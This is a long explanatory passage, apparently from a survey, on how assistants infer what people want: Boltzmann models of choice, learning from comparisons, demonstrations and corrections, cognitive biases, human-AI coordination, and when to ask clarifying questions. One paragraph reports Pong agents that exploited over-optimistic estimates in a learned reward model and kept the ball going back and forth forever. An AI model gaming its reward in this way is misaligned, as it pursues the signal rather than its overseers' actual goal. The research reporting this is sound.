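Now suppose A is worth 2 more than B under both goals. A person with either goal picks A 88% of the time, so the two probabilities cancel and the belief stays at 0.5 whatever she picks. The question has wasted her time. If both goals favour A but by different margins, say 2 and 0.5, picking A raises the probability of the first goal slightly, to 0.59. That gain comes entirely from assumptions about how often people make mistakes, so a designer shouldn't rely on it. An assistant learns much more from pairs on which the goals disagree, and it can look for them when it chooses its questions.

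Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it adds as little as possible to one modest assumption, that the person's choices are on average within some distance of the best. The larger that distance, the lower β is. But the formula also implies that people almost never make big mistakes, when in fact they sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose A is worth 10 more than B under the first goal and exactly as much as B under the second. If the person selects B by accident, that one slip would cut the probability of the first goal from 0.5 to about 0.0001. If the model allows a 10% chance that the person answers at random, the same slip cuts it to 0.09, and later answers can correct the error.

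### Treating every signal as a choice

The formula needs a list of the options the person chose from. That list is obvious when someone compares two things, but much less obvious when she grabs a robot's arm. Jeon and colleagues propose one method for all such signals. The designer lists what the person could have done instead, works out which robot behaviour each alternative stands for, and then applies the usual formula.

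They illustrate the recipe with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping the rug clean, or reaching the far side.

**Comparisons.** The person sees two routes and picks one. If both reach the far side and only one crosses the rug, her answer rules out half the possible reward functions, but doesn't show whether she wants the robot to reach the far side. Comparisons are easy for her because she only has to recognise the better behaviour. However, Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that each answer carries little information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit. Bıyık therefore also studies richer forms, such as rankings, picking the best of many, and saying how much better one option is.

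**Demonstrations.** The person performs the task herself, and the assistant treats every other route she could have taken as an option she turned down. One demonstration can therefore show both that she wants to reach the far side and that she wants to avoid the rug. But demonstrating a task takes skill. Bıyık lists the usual reasons why demonstrations to robots are poor: remote control is hard, robots have many joints, and people have limited attention. A demonstration makes sense when the person can do the task well and the assistant knows little about her goal.

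**Corrections.** The person pushes the robot's arm while it moves. The alternatives are all the other pushes she could have given, including none. Jeon and colleagues turn a push into a complete route by smoothly bending the planned route through the new point while keeping its two ends fixed. In the rug example, a correction reveals nearly as much as a demonstration, except that every corrected route still ends at the far side, so it cannot show whether she wants the robot there. Similarly, when somebody edits a sentence in a draft, the assistant can treat the edit as a comparison in which she preferred her version to the original. Corrections suit an assistant that is already close to right and a person who is watching anyway. They reveal less about the parts she left alone, since she may have approved of them or not looked at them.

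**Instructions.** Instructions take little effort to give and can convey a lot, but the assistant has to work out which behaviours they describe. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey perfectly by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The recipe captures this reasoning because it includes the sentences the person could have used but didn't.

Suppose the person wants the robot either to cross to the other side of a pond or to stay put, with equal odds. The right behaviour is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. She could say "stay still", which describes only staying put, or "do not go into the water", which fits both staying put and walking round the pond. "Stay still" is worth 1 if she wants the robot to stay and 0 if she wants it to cross, while "do not go into the water" is worth 0.5 on average under either goal. With β = 5, she says "do not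 go into the water" with probability 0.92 if she wants the robot to cross and 0.08 if she wants it to stay. Hearing this instruction raises the probability that she wants the robot to cross from 0.5 to 0.92, so the robot should start walking. A literal reading would leave the probability at 0.5, because the instruction fits both behaviours.

| Channel | Cost to the person | What it reveals | When to choose it |
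|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A few seconds, no skill at the task | Which of two behaviours is better, at most one bit | The goal is roughly known and needs refining, or nobody can demonstrate the task |
| Demonstration | Time, skill and control of the equipment | A preference over every route she could have taken | Little is known and she does the task well |
| Correction | Attention while the assistant works | What is wrong with the present plan, and roughly how to fix it | The assistant is nearly right and she is watching |
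| Instruction | A few words | A whole class of acceptable behaviour, with gaps | She can name what matters and the assistant can link her words to actions |

People also reveal their goals without trying. If a carpet is spotless even though it lies on the shortest path through a room, someone has probably been walking around it. Praise and blame are harder to interpret because, as Jeon and colleagues note, people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it. A robot that is scolded did worse than expected, but it may still have done quite well. The type of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged its arm probably thinks its plan can't be fixed.

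To combine signals, the assistant multiplies their probabilities under each goal, and it can use a different β for each channel. If the comparison above has raised the probability of the first goal to 0.77, and the person then makes a correction that is three times as likely under that goal, the probability rises to 0.91. Multiplying in this way requires the signals to be independent once the goal is fixed. If one misunderstanding led to both the answer and the correction, the assistant would count the same mistake twice.

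In their simulated tests, Jeon and colleagues had the robot select whichever channel it expected to give the most information. It did best by requesting demonstrations at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons later. Designers can use this order by default, though the tests ignored that some channels take more of a person's time than others. The recipe's weak point is the list of alternatives. If the assistant's list includes a short path that was in fact closed to the person, it will wrongly infer that she dislikes short paths.

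### The comparison experiment of 2017

Comparisons became the main way for machines to learn what people want largely through a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people could judge but not demonstrate, such as moving a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

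Christiano and colleagues built a system that ran three processes at once. An agent practised a task. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and said which was better, that they were equal, or that she couldn't tell. A neural network learned to predict these answers with the two-option Boltzmann formula, adjusted for a 10% chance of a random answer, and the agent received the network's predictions as its reward. Christiano and colleagues describe this as an assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

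Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also positive for steps that usually lead to success.

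Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat a standard agent trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each experiment with human raters took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. Each was run only once, so small differences between games mean little.

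In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and computing about $25. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) estimated in *Learning through human feedback* that a person had to review only about 0.1% of an agent's behaviour, but added that thousands of comparisons would still be too many for real-world use.

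In the same experiment, some Pong agents whose raters had answered only at the beginning of training learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent keeps reaching situations nobody has rated, where the network's estimates may be too high, and then seeks those situations out. Fresh answers during training prevented this, which is good evidence for the programme's claim that a machine should keep receiving information about the goal while it learns.

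### Whether to assume that people are teaching

Boltzmann rationality in its plain form describes somebody who pursues her goal as if no assistant were watching. The paperclip example showed why she might do better by choosing actions that inform the assistant. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she acts to teach. They label a robot by the kind of person it expects, and ask which assumption is safer when the robot can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with.

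In their illustration, a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. When grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it's allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3, while a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain of it. That certainty is unfounded if she was literal, but if she was teaching, the first robot has learned less than it could.

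Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot with a teacher scores at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof starts with a pedagogic robot and a literal person. Replacing the robot with a literal one can't lower the score, because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person. Replacing the person with a teacher can't lower it either, because a teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.

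They then tested the robots on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person moved across a grid to a goal, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the person points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others also earned money for the score a learner got after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. In line with the theorem, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

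Part of the reason is that people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and barely affected the literal robot. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

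A more accurate model of people wouldn't necessarily help a robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan construct an example, restated here with the kitchen from the assistance game. Nine people cook. Of the three who want a sandwich, two start with bread and one with meat. Of the six who want soup, two start with meat and four with tomatoes. One human model has these frequencies right, while another wrongly assumes that two thirds of soup cooks start with meat. The accurate model makes the observed actions four times as probable, but the inaccurate one infers the goals better. The difference comes from meat, the only ambiguous ingredient. When someone starts with meat, the inaccurate model gives soup a probability of 2/3 and the accurate model gives it 1/2, and two of the three people who started with meat did want soup. But this result depends on the robot treating both meals as equally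 common when soup is twice as common. With the correct starting odds, the accurate model would also give 2/3. The practical advice is to test a human model on how well it recovers goals, and to check the starting odds too.

Lazarski and Fisac replied in July 2026 that a literal robot can become impossible to correct. Their block-building task contains such a trap: a person who wanted shape A, with both remaining blocks at the side, got shape B whatever she did, because the robot's initial belief in A was only 25%. In general, if the robot gives A a probability of b before she moves, a block at the side raises it to

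b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

The ½ is the chance that somebody who wants B would also start at the side. The result is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that she never makes a mistake. It reaches one half, where the robot switches to A, only when b reaches one third, so the trap exists when b is below that.

Their solution is a pedagogic robot, which models the person as knowing how a literal robot would react. If the person never makes a mistake, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A to 1 from any starting point. This works only if people act on such reasoning reliably. Under Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, with b = 0.25 and the modeled literal robot's reliability set to 1, a person with β = 1 raises the belief only to 0.40, which is again too low. A person with β = 5 raises it to 0.86.

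The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose that in the same task, b = 0.25 and a quarter of people actually want A.

| Robot | Right shape when people ignore the robot | Right shape when people teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Pedagogic | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B, so it satisfies everyone who wants B and nobody who wants A. The pedagogic robot satisfies everyone who wants A, but it misreads the half of B-wanting people who happen to start at the side. These numbers fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, in which the literal robot is safer on average if people don't teach. The average leaves out what Lazarski and Fisac care about, which is whether people can adapt to the robot. A person who wants B can learn to start on top for the pedagogic robot, but no move gets the literal robot to build A. The pedagogic reading therefore looks better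 for people who use the same assistant repeatedly and can learn how it responds, and the literal reading looks better for people who use it once.

Lazarski and Fisac's guarantee covers a narrow class of problems. Each goal needs an action that a teacher would choose for that goal and no other, so there must be at least as many actions as goals. The person must also be able to signal the goal without giving anything up, which excludes the paperclip example, where the person gave up 0.02 to teach. They leave actions that point to several goals for later work, and they report no tests with people. The trap depends on the person being able to do nothing except place one block. If she could say "both at the side", or take a block away, the literal robot would be easy to correct.

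### People who procrastinate or give in to temptation

Both readings assume that a person's mistakes are random, but many go in the same direction every time. In slides titled *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Owain Evans, then at Oxford, gives the example of a person who smokes every week but wants to quit. He reports that temptation and procrastination can make the results of ordinary inference arbitrarily wrong, even in simple problems.

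More data can make this worse. Suppose a vegetarian cafe is better for a person than a donut shop by a margin of 1, but she gives in to temptation and eats at the donut shop on 20 days out of 30, and at the cafe on the other 10. An assistant with β = 1 compares two possible goals, one that favours the cafe by 1 and another that favours donuts by 1. Each visit to the donut shop multiplies the odds for donuts by e, and each visit to the cafe divides them by e. After 30 days the odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of donuts.

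*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) included the bias in its model of the human. The model used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after d days counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Somebody who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the discounted values are $100 and $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because the discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

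Evans and colleagues' model distinguishes people who foresee that they will be tempted from people who don't. Alice doesn't foresee it. She takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth does foresee it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Under the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational, either path would look like a string of odd errors. An assistant that allows for temptation can infer from either path that the person would rather eat at the cafe. Given three episodes in which someone chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, the model put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 0.59. A model that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts.

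A belief of 0.59 is weak, but an assistant should probably be that uncertain after three observations. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, then asked them to judge explanations of Alice's and Beth's paths. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. This shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that people's inferences about one another are correct.

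The method requires the designer to know which biases to include and to describe each one exactly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that describing a bias exactly is harder than it looks. In its example, an agent can go home, which is worth 0, buy a gym membership and go home, worth −1, or buy one and exercise, worth 1. At first it prefers to buy and exercise, but this preference doesn't last. Only exponential discounting, with a fixed factor γ per step, keeps preferences consistent over time. With any other kind, the designer has to decide whether the agent foresees its change of mind and how it responds, and different decisions lead to different inferences from the same behaviour.

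### Can behaviour separate goals from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an assistant can't avoid such decisions by learning a person's biases and goals together, however much it observes her, unless it makes further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which includes all her biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. The assistant sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

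Alice's visit to the donut shop fits all of these accounts:

- She prefers the cafe, and her planner gives in to temptation.
- She values exactly the steps she took, and her planner is perfect.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces those steps regardless.
- She hates exactly the steps she took, and her planner always picks the worst option.

They predict the same behaviour on every future day, so watching her for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the assistant knows what she would do in every situation, and the problem remains. They also use earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

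Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations, but the paper's main result is that this fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough to reproduce Alice's behaviour. The last three accounts contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The sensible account must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, which makes it longer. Moreover, reversing the sign of its reward function and having the planner minimise instead of maximise gives an explanation of nearly the same length with the opposite goal. The result isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language that makes the sensible account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that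 no reasonable language would do this.

They conclude that the designer must supply "normative assumptions", which are claims about the person's goals or planner that nobody can deduce from behaviour. One example is Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the planner that always picks the worst option. They accept that inference based on such assumptions works well on many well-defined problems. An assistant can therefore still learn from people despite the theorem, but its conclusions are only as good as an assumption that it can't check against its own data.

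Several other assumptions might work better. Evans and colleagues list known biases. Another approach learns the planner, either from data while keeping it close to Boltzmann rationality or from examples in which researchers already know the goal. A third treats biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time, which would narrow the range of planners worth considering. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this third approach can work in practice and object that it equates people's goals with those of evolution. They are more hopeful about using the fact that people often agree on when somebody is being irrational. This agreement suggests that people share normative assumptions, which a designer could try to collect from judgements like those of the 120 participants.

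The assistant can also reasonably ask Alice what she wants, but the theorem still applies because her reply is one more piece of behaviour. To interpret it, the assistant has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. For ordinary requests, this seems much safer than assuming that everything people do is good for them.

### When the goal is known but the person isn't

A wrong model of human behavior is harmful even when the goal is already known. The standard test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves, so each has to anticipate the other.

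Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others by having a population of agents practise together. They also built a simple model that imitated human players and trained agents to work with it. The agents from self-play and population training did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents trained to work with it. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself can develop habits that no person would follow or understand.

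The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to agents adapting to their partner. In a separate test, a planning algorithm benefited from a model of its partner only when that model was exact. An approximate human model can therefore be useful, but it probably helps less with people than in simulation. Researchers have since compared several human models in Minecraft, where the assistant also has to infer the goal.

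Later work on Overcooked mostly widened the range of partners in training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out that variety in skill and style isn't enough. In its example, a person dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with FCP, a method whose training partners all tried to maximise the game's score, ignored the person's tomatoes, added onions and produced a worthless mixed soup. The paper proposes including partners with their own preferences, even preferences that lower the game's score. The agent must then once again infer the person's goal, since the game's score doesn't quite match it.

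*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents to handle a range of conventions, such as which way to walk around a kitchen. In one cramped layout, its CoMeDi method was the only one tested to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The margin was narrow and the result comes from a single kitchen, but it shows that an agent can coordinate well with people without an exact model of any of them. Fewer than half of the situations that arose with real users clearly matched a single convention.

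Other researchers gave the players more ways to communicate. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) added text and speech, so the person can tell the agent what she is about to do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) added arrows that show the person where the agent will probably go next, so she can do some of the adapting.

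## Deciding when to ask and when to act

An assistant that thinks a person probably wants soup has to decide whether it is sure enough to start cooking or should ask her first. Each question takes some of her time. The usual way to choose comes from 1960s decision theory, which values information by how much it improves the decision that follows.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the assistant learns something before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question in a form equivalent to this:

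value of a question = (sum over possible answers of: probability of the answer × expected result of the best action after hearing it) − expected result of the best action now

The assistant should ask if this value is greater than the cost to the person of reading the question and answering it.

Suppose somebody tells an assistant to book a hotel room for "next Friday". The assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to the Friday of this week and 0.3 to the Friday after. The right booking is worth 10 to the person and the wrong one −10, because the hotel gives no refunds. If the assistant books the likelier date without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it asks which Friday the person means and gets a correct answer, it books the right date, worth 10. Asking therefore adds 6, so the assistant should ask if the inconvenience of asking is less than 6 on the same scale.

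A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the assistant's decision. Suppose the trip is equally likely to be for work or for pleasure, and the assistant would book the same room either way. Asking about the purpose would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking about the date would remove only 0.88 bits, so an assistant that picks questions by how much they reduce uncertainty would ask about the purpose.

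Unreliable answers also make a question less valuable. If the person names the right Friday only 80% of the time, following her answer gives an expected result of 6, so the question is worth 2. If she is right 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because her answer shifts the assistant's belief too little to change which date it would book.

Apart from the time and effort a question takes, the value of information is never negative for an assistant that updates its belief correctly, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The only reasons not to ask are therefore that the question takes time and effort or that there is a better alternative. The most common alternative is to act and let the person correct the result.

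Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation, so a wrong booking does no lasting harm, but the time and annoyance of cancelling and rebooking subtract 3 from its value to the person. Acting without asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1, while asking a question that subtracts 2 is worth only 8. Asking is better only if the question subtracts less than 0.9, the expected loss from having to redo the booking.

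| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Book now, no refunds | 4 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 2 | 8 |
| Book now, person can cancel and always notices a mistake | 9.1 |
| Book now, person can cancel but notices only half of mistakes | 6.55 |

The last row matters for real assistants because corrections can replace questions only if people catch the errors. In this example, acting first is the better plan only if the person notices at least 78% of wrong bookings. People who use an assistant for work they can't check themselves may not come close to that.

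### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Many systems follow a simpler rule and ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level such as 90%. But the right threshold depends on the penalty for asking and on how much a mistake matters. In the hotel example, if p is the probability of the likelier date and c is the penalty for asking a question, the assistant should ask when 20 × (1 − p) is greater than c. The threshold is 90% when c is 2 and 97.5% when c is 0.5. If c stayed at 0.5 but the booking mattered only a tenth as much, the threshold would drop to 75%.

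Dong and colleagues tested this with two games of 20 questions. In one, the assistant guessed an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it picked the right disease from 15, using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. They also used flight recommendations and an online shopping task with details such as size and colour removed. Across these tasks and several penalties for asking questions, calculating the value of information matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the two guessing games together, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

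Dong and colleagues' method, which they describe as parameter-free, doesn't require anyone to tune a threshold, but someone still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth compared with a minute of the user's time. The calculation makes that judgement explicit, but it uses the numbers it is given even if they are wrong.

### How REVOIR makes the choice

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published a method called REVOIR that also takes corrections into account. It runs on an ordinary language model without further training. In their question-answering test, a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. REVOIR then does the following:

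1. **Propose intents.** The model lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.
2. **Weight them.** The model scores from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation, and the program rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. These scores are a rough substitute for Bayes' rule.
3. **Simulate answers.** The model writes five candidate questions. For each question and each intent, it writes the answer that a user with that intent would give, updates the weights, and drafts the reply it would then send.
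4. **Simulate corrections.** The model also drafts the reply it could send immediately. If the user is able to respond, it writes the correction that each intent would lead to and a second reply. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight.
5. **Compare.** The model scores every draft against every intent. REVOIR averages the scores by weight and subtracts the cost of the words that the user has to read and write. It asks the best question if that comes out ahead of replying now.

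For the hotel booking, the fourth step would give a 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 chance of a correction, which leads to the same 9.1 as before.

The model proposes intents again after each message, so it can still add a meaning it missed at first. An assistant with a fixed list of goals can't do this. But the same language model supplies the intents, the weights, the simulated answers and the scores. If it doesn't propose the 1973 television film as something the user might mean, the scores will give no reason to check.

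REVOIR also assumes that the assistant will act as soon as it has an answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the hotel request leaves open both the city and the date, with two equally likely options for each. The assistant may also book nothing, which is worth 0. Learning the city still leaves an even chance of the wrong date, so the best expected result stays at 0 and the question looks worthless. The same is true of asking only for the date. Asking both would raise the expected result to 10, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead would do nothing, unless its options included a single message with both questions.

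### What REVOIR achieved

The first test domain was a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. These are the results for users whose preferences the methods had not seen in training or in examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
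|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct, a prompt that mixes reasoning and actions | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

For users already seen, REVOIR reached 58.8% and the fine-tuned model 44.1%. The 56.0% figure is fairer, because in this test REVOIR's prompt included those users' real preferences, though without identifying which preferences belonged to which user.

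REVOIR therefore did better than the fine-tuned model with about a fifth of the questions. But the value calculation doesn't explain all of the improvement. The versions in the table track a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the user drinks coffee with milk. Another version made the same calculation over complete preference profiles, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, no better than the ReAct prompt. Calculating the value of a question seems to help only when the assistant has a good way to represent what it doesn't know.

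The second domain was ambiguous factual questions, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that tries to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the answer. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and generous word limits, the variant asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions, received 1.3 corrections and scored 0.562. The variant still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections.

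The gains in correctness are small. The same model with a plain ReAct prompt scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions and used about an eighth as much text. On this evidence, the main reason to use REVOIR with a small model is that it can save users effort when they can correct its answers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried giving models more time to reason. With GPT-5.4-mini and the ReAct prompt, any reasoning setting above "low" led to very few questions, and the answers improved only slightly and irregularly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question. Developers would need to test whether more reasoning helps a model ask when it should, because it may make the model ask less.

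All the users in these tests were language models. Nine people reviewed some of the conversations, and in 72 of 89 cases they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory. In most of the other cases, the simulated user rejected an answer that people would have accepted. This strictness may make clarification look somewhat more necessary than it is. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "just go with your best guess", which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on perfectly cooperative users.

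### Training an assistant to ask better questions

REVOIR chooses among questions that a language model can already write. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write more useful questions. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a natural request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, saw only this request, while a simulated user saw the full description and answered the assistant's questions without volunteering anything else.

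At the end of each conversation, the assistant wrote its own description of the image, and its reward was the share of the removed details that this description recovered. For each request, the training program ran 32 conversations and reinforced the behaviour in those that scored above the group's average. A detail that anyone could guess from the request raised all 32 scores about equally, so the training mostly rewarded good questions.

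On 78 new descriptions, each model could ask a patient simulated user as many questions as there were missing details. The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, respectively. Training hadn't made the model better at guessing, so the improvement must have come from the conversation.

Two other results were less encouraging. In one, the assistant could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details, and could decide for itself when to stop. The trained models stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per missing detail. This is not very surprising, because the assistant had not practised deciding when to stop. During training, it always kept asking until it reached the limit or the user stopped answering.

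Pranav and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. But when they tested both versions with these impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. The difference is small, but there is no sign that training with impatient users helped.

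### The trial with people

The team then ran a preregistered trial, recording their plan before collecting data. They analysed 456 rounds from 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they wanted, up to 15. A program then generated one image from the assistant's final description. Each person did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the model trained on patient users, in random order and without seeing the final description.

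| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Duration in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Words in the whole exchange | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant led to better matches with fewer questions and in less time. The last row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first request, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The gain from conversation was almost twice as large with the trained assistant, but it was small in both cases. The team did not establish whether people were happier with the results.

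People also read and wrote more with the trained assistant. Its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer, after adjusting for differences between conditions. Counting only the number of questions would therefore overstate how much effort the training saved.

The drop from 4.90 to 2.81 answers has two possible explanations. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have told the assistant enough, which would make the shorter conversations a sign of better questions. Long questions may also have tired people sooner. The better matches support the first explanation, and so does the finding that the trained assistant's advantage was clearest in rounds with three to five answers. But the trial didn't separate the two explanations.

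The trial is good evidence that training with simulated users can teach a model to ask questions that work with real users. It provides little evidence about when an assistant should stop asking, because both assistants kept asking and left that decision to the participant. Participants could also look at exactly what they wanted at any time, which most people who delegate a task can't do.

### Telling the assistant what a question costs

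The MIT team's reward put no price on a question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant whose instructions include the price. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has, the assistant can guess that the user means the men's team, give the answers for both the men's and the women's team, or ask which team the user means. Its reward is

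accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100. A driver listening to the assistant might want a high β, because long answers are hard to follow by ear, while someone at a desk might prefer a long answer to another round of conversation.

Being able to cover several readings also changes the value of a question. If the assistant in the hotel example could hold rooms on both dates, and doing so were worth 8 whichever date was right, a question about the date would be worth only 2.

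Berant and colleagues generated many conversations for each query and price, found which sequence of actions earned the most on average, and trained Gemma 2 9B on the best examples of it. They averaged over the possible meanings so that the model wouldn't learn to copy lucky guesses. The table shows how often different models asked a question as they raised α:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
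| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose, and it also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less, so newer models may need less training for this, but it gave multiple answers so often that its total reward on ambiguous queries was even lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

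The trained model learned to ask less when asking was penalized more heavily, but it often stopped asking about the wrong queries, so the overall rates make it look better than it was on individual queries. Raising the penalty, α, from 0 to 20 should change whether the assistant asks about some queries and not others. On the general-knowledge questions, the model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and 49% of the changes it did make were right. On questions about financial documents, the figures were 62% and 58%.

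### Does the assistant ask when it is unsure?

It is hard to tell in open conversation whether a question was necessary. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which this is easier to measure. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and has to pick the right grid. The researchers first made the models choose, then repeated the test with an instruction to ask for clarification when uncertain.

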